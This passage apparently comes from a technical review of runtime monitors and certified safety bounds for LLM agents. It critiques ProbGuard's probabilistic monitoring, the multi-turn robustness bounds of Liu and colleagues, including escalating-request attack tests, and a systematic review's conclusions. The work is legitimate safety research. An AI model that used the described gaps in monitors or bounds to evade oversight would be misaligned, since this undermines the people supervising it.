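ProbGuard's "probably approximately correct" guarantee relates the number of recorded runs to the accuracy of the warnings. It applies to situations like the recorded ones. If the airline has no recordings of customers who push back, the chain has no data on how the agent treats them. The assumption that only the current state matters can also fail. An agent may refuse the first "just do it" and comply with the third, in which case the chain needs a separate state for each repetition of the request. Both problems return when the provider updates the model. AgentGuard, a related system outside the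 main review, partly avoids these problems by continuing to learn while the agent runs.

Dantas and colleagues suggest that probabilistic monitoring avoids the verifier tax, the low rate at which agents complete tasks safely when a verifier checks their actions, because it warns a human instead of blocking the agent. But *ProbGuard* describes the system as enforcement that can itself intervene. An agent may respond as badly to an early intervention as to a late one, and none of the reviewed studies compares probabilistic monitoring with strict blocking on the same tasks.

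### Certified robustness over several turns

A learned chain describes typical behaviour, not the worst case that a determined attacker looks for. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to calculate a minimum level of safety against every attacker of a certain kind. They study whether chat models refuse harmful requests, but the same mathematics would apply if "safe" meant "follows the protocol".

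They define ρₖ as the lowest probability, over all permitted attackers, that the model stays safe for k turns. Let p be the lowest probability of staying safe for one more turn, over all safe situations and permitted messages. Then

ρₖ ≥ pᵏ.

If p is 0.95, this bound guarantees a 60 percent chance that the model stays safe for 10 turns, 36 percent for 20 and 8 percent for 50. Liu and colleagues show that the bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because a model that is safe with probability p at each turn, regardless of what came before, meets it exactly.

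Two assumptions about how conversations behave may give a better bound on the probability that a whole conversation is safe. One is that conversations fall into a few "modes", such as clusters of similar topics, and that the model is very safe within each mode but less safe when the conversation moves between modes. The bound is then the product of the probabilities for each step. In one example, a 20-turn conversation has 17 turns within modes, each safe with probability 0.98, and three moves between modes, each safe with probability 0.7. The product is about 24 percent, compared with 12 percent if every turn is safe with probability 0.9.

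The other assumption, "safety persistence", is that after any safe situation, there is a probability of at least β that the next one is also safe and not much closer to an unsafe situation. This yields ρₖ ≥ βᵏ, which Liu and colleagues present as an improvement when β is greater than p. But under their definitions β can't exceed p, because the probability that the next situation is safe and also keeps its distance can't exceed the probability that it is safe. Yet for LLaMA-2, an open model from 2023, the paper uses estimates of 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p.

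The paper's results for the two assumptions combined contain another contradiction. For a conversation with τ moves between modes, the combined formula equals the modes formula multiplied by β^τ. Since β is at most 1, the combined bound can't be higher than the modes bound. But for LLaMA-2 over five turns, the paper reports a combined bound of 0.36 and a modes bound of 0.34, so at least some of the published bounds don't follow from the theorems.

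The theorems also require worst-case probabilities over every possible message, but the researchers estimated them from the share of safe responses in about 100 random samples per mode. A rare message that always elicits an unsafe response would probably not appear in such a sample. The theorem requires the modes to cover every safe situation, but the modes came from 500 safe conversations, and their boundaries exclude up to a tenth of those. Conversations under attack may be quite different from all 500.

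| Model | Turns | Reported lower bound | Safe in tests with escalating requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 55% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 51% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 28% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5 | 36% | 55% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 20 | 2% | 22% |

Liu and colleagues take the gap between the last two columns as confirmation that the bounds hold. But a lower bound on the worst case must hold against the strongest attack, and these tests used fixed scripts that began with harmless questions and escalated. They describe these scripts as weaker than the adaptive attack the scripts imitate. With only 100 trials per setting, measured rates near 50 percent are also uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, more than the 5 points or less they report.

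Even correct bounds of this kind would be of little use to the airline, because they cover only attackers who change up to five characters of a reference message. Four changes can turn "yes" into "wait", which reverses its meaning, but five can't turn it into "just do it and stop asking". A useful bound would have to cover everything a customer might reasonably write, and nobody has a practical way to calculate such a bound for a language model.

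### What the systematic review concludes

Dantas and colleagues conclude that no existing approach combines five properties. An approach with all five would be sound, so that its approval can be trusted, and complete, which they mostly use to mean that it covers the whole run and not just the next action. It would also scale to long tasks, use a specification that captures what people meant, and leave the agent able to do its work. Runtime monitors come closest in practice, but the review describes their guarantees as limited to one step or a short horizon. Static checks need a fixed workflow, model checking struggles with large systems, and language models used as judges do not guarantee soundness.

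This summarizes the field fairly but is too pessimistic about simple rules. The three-state search showed that a gate that checks one call at a time can still guarantee the yes rule for a conversation of any length. The gate can't guarantee that a customer's words are interpreted correctly, and its effect on task success remains uncertain.

One person chose the review's 38 studies, and when three of its authors later repeated the search, they found 11 relevant studies that the review had missed. Its conclusion that no approach has all five properties therefore covers only part of the literature.

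Dantas and colleagues grade the evidence for their nine main claims using GRADE, a scale from medical research. Each claim starts at "High" and loses a level for each kind of weakness, such as relying on a single study or a narrow set of tasks. Two claims end at "Moderate" and seven at "Very Low".

The two claims rated Moderate are that none of 16 agents scored above 60 percent on a safety benchmark with 2,000 cases, and that language models write LTL formulas with valid syntax more than 90 percent of the time. Neither shows that a verification method works. GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low rather than High, so following them would reduce both claims to Low.

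The claims rated Very Low include ProbGuard's 15.84-second warnings, AgentProof's speed, and the 100 percent conformance that Agent-C and AgentSpec achieved in their tests. The rating makes sense for the warning time, which could easily change in another study, but less so for Agent-C's 100 percent, which follows from a proof about the written rules. More experiments are unlikely to change that figure, but they could measure how often the rules fail to capture the policy's intent and how many legitimate tasks the agent fails because of the rules.
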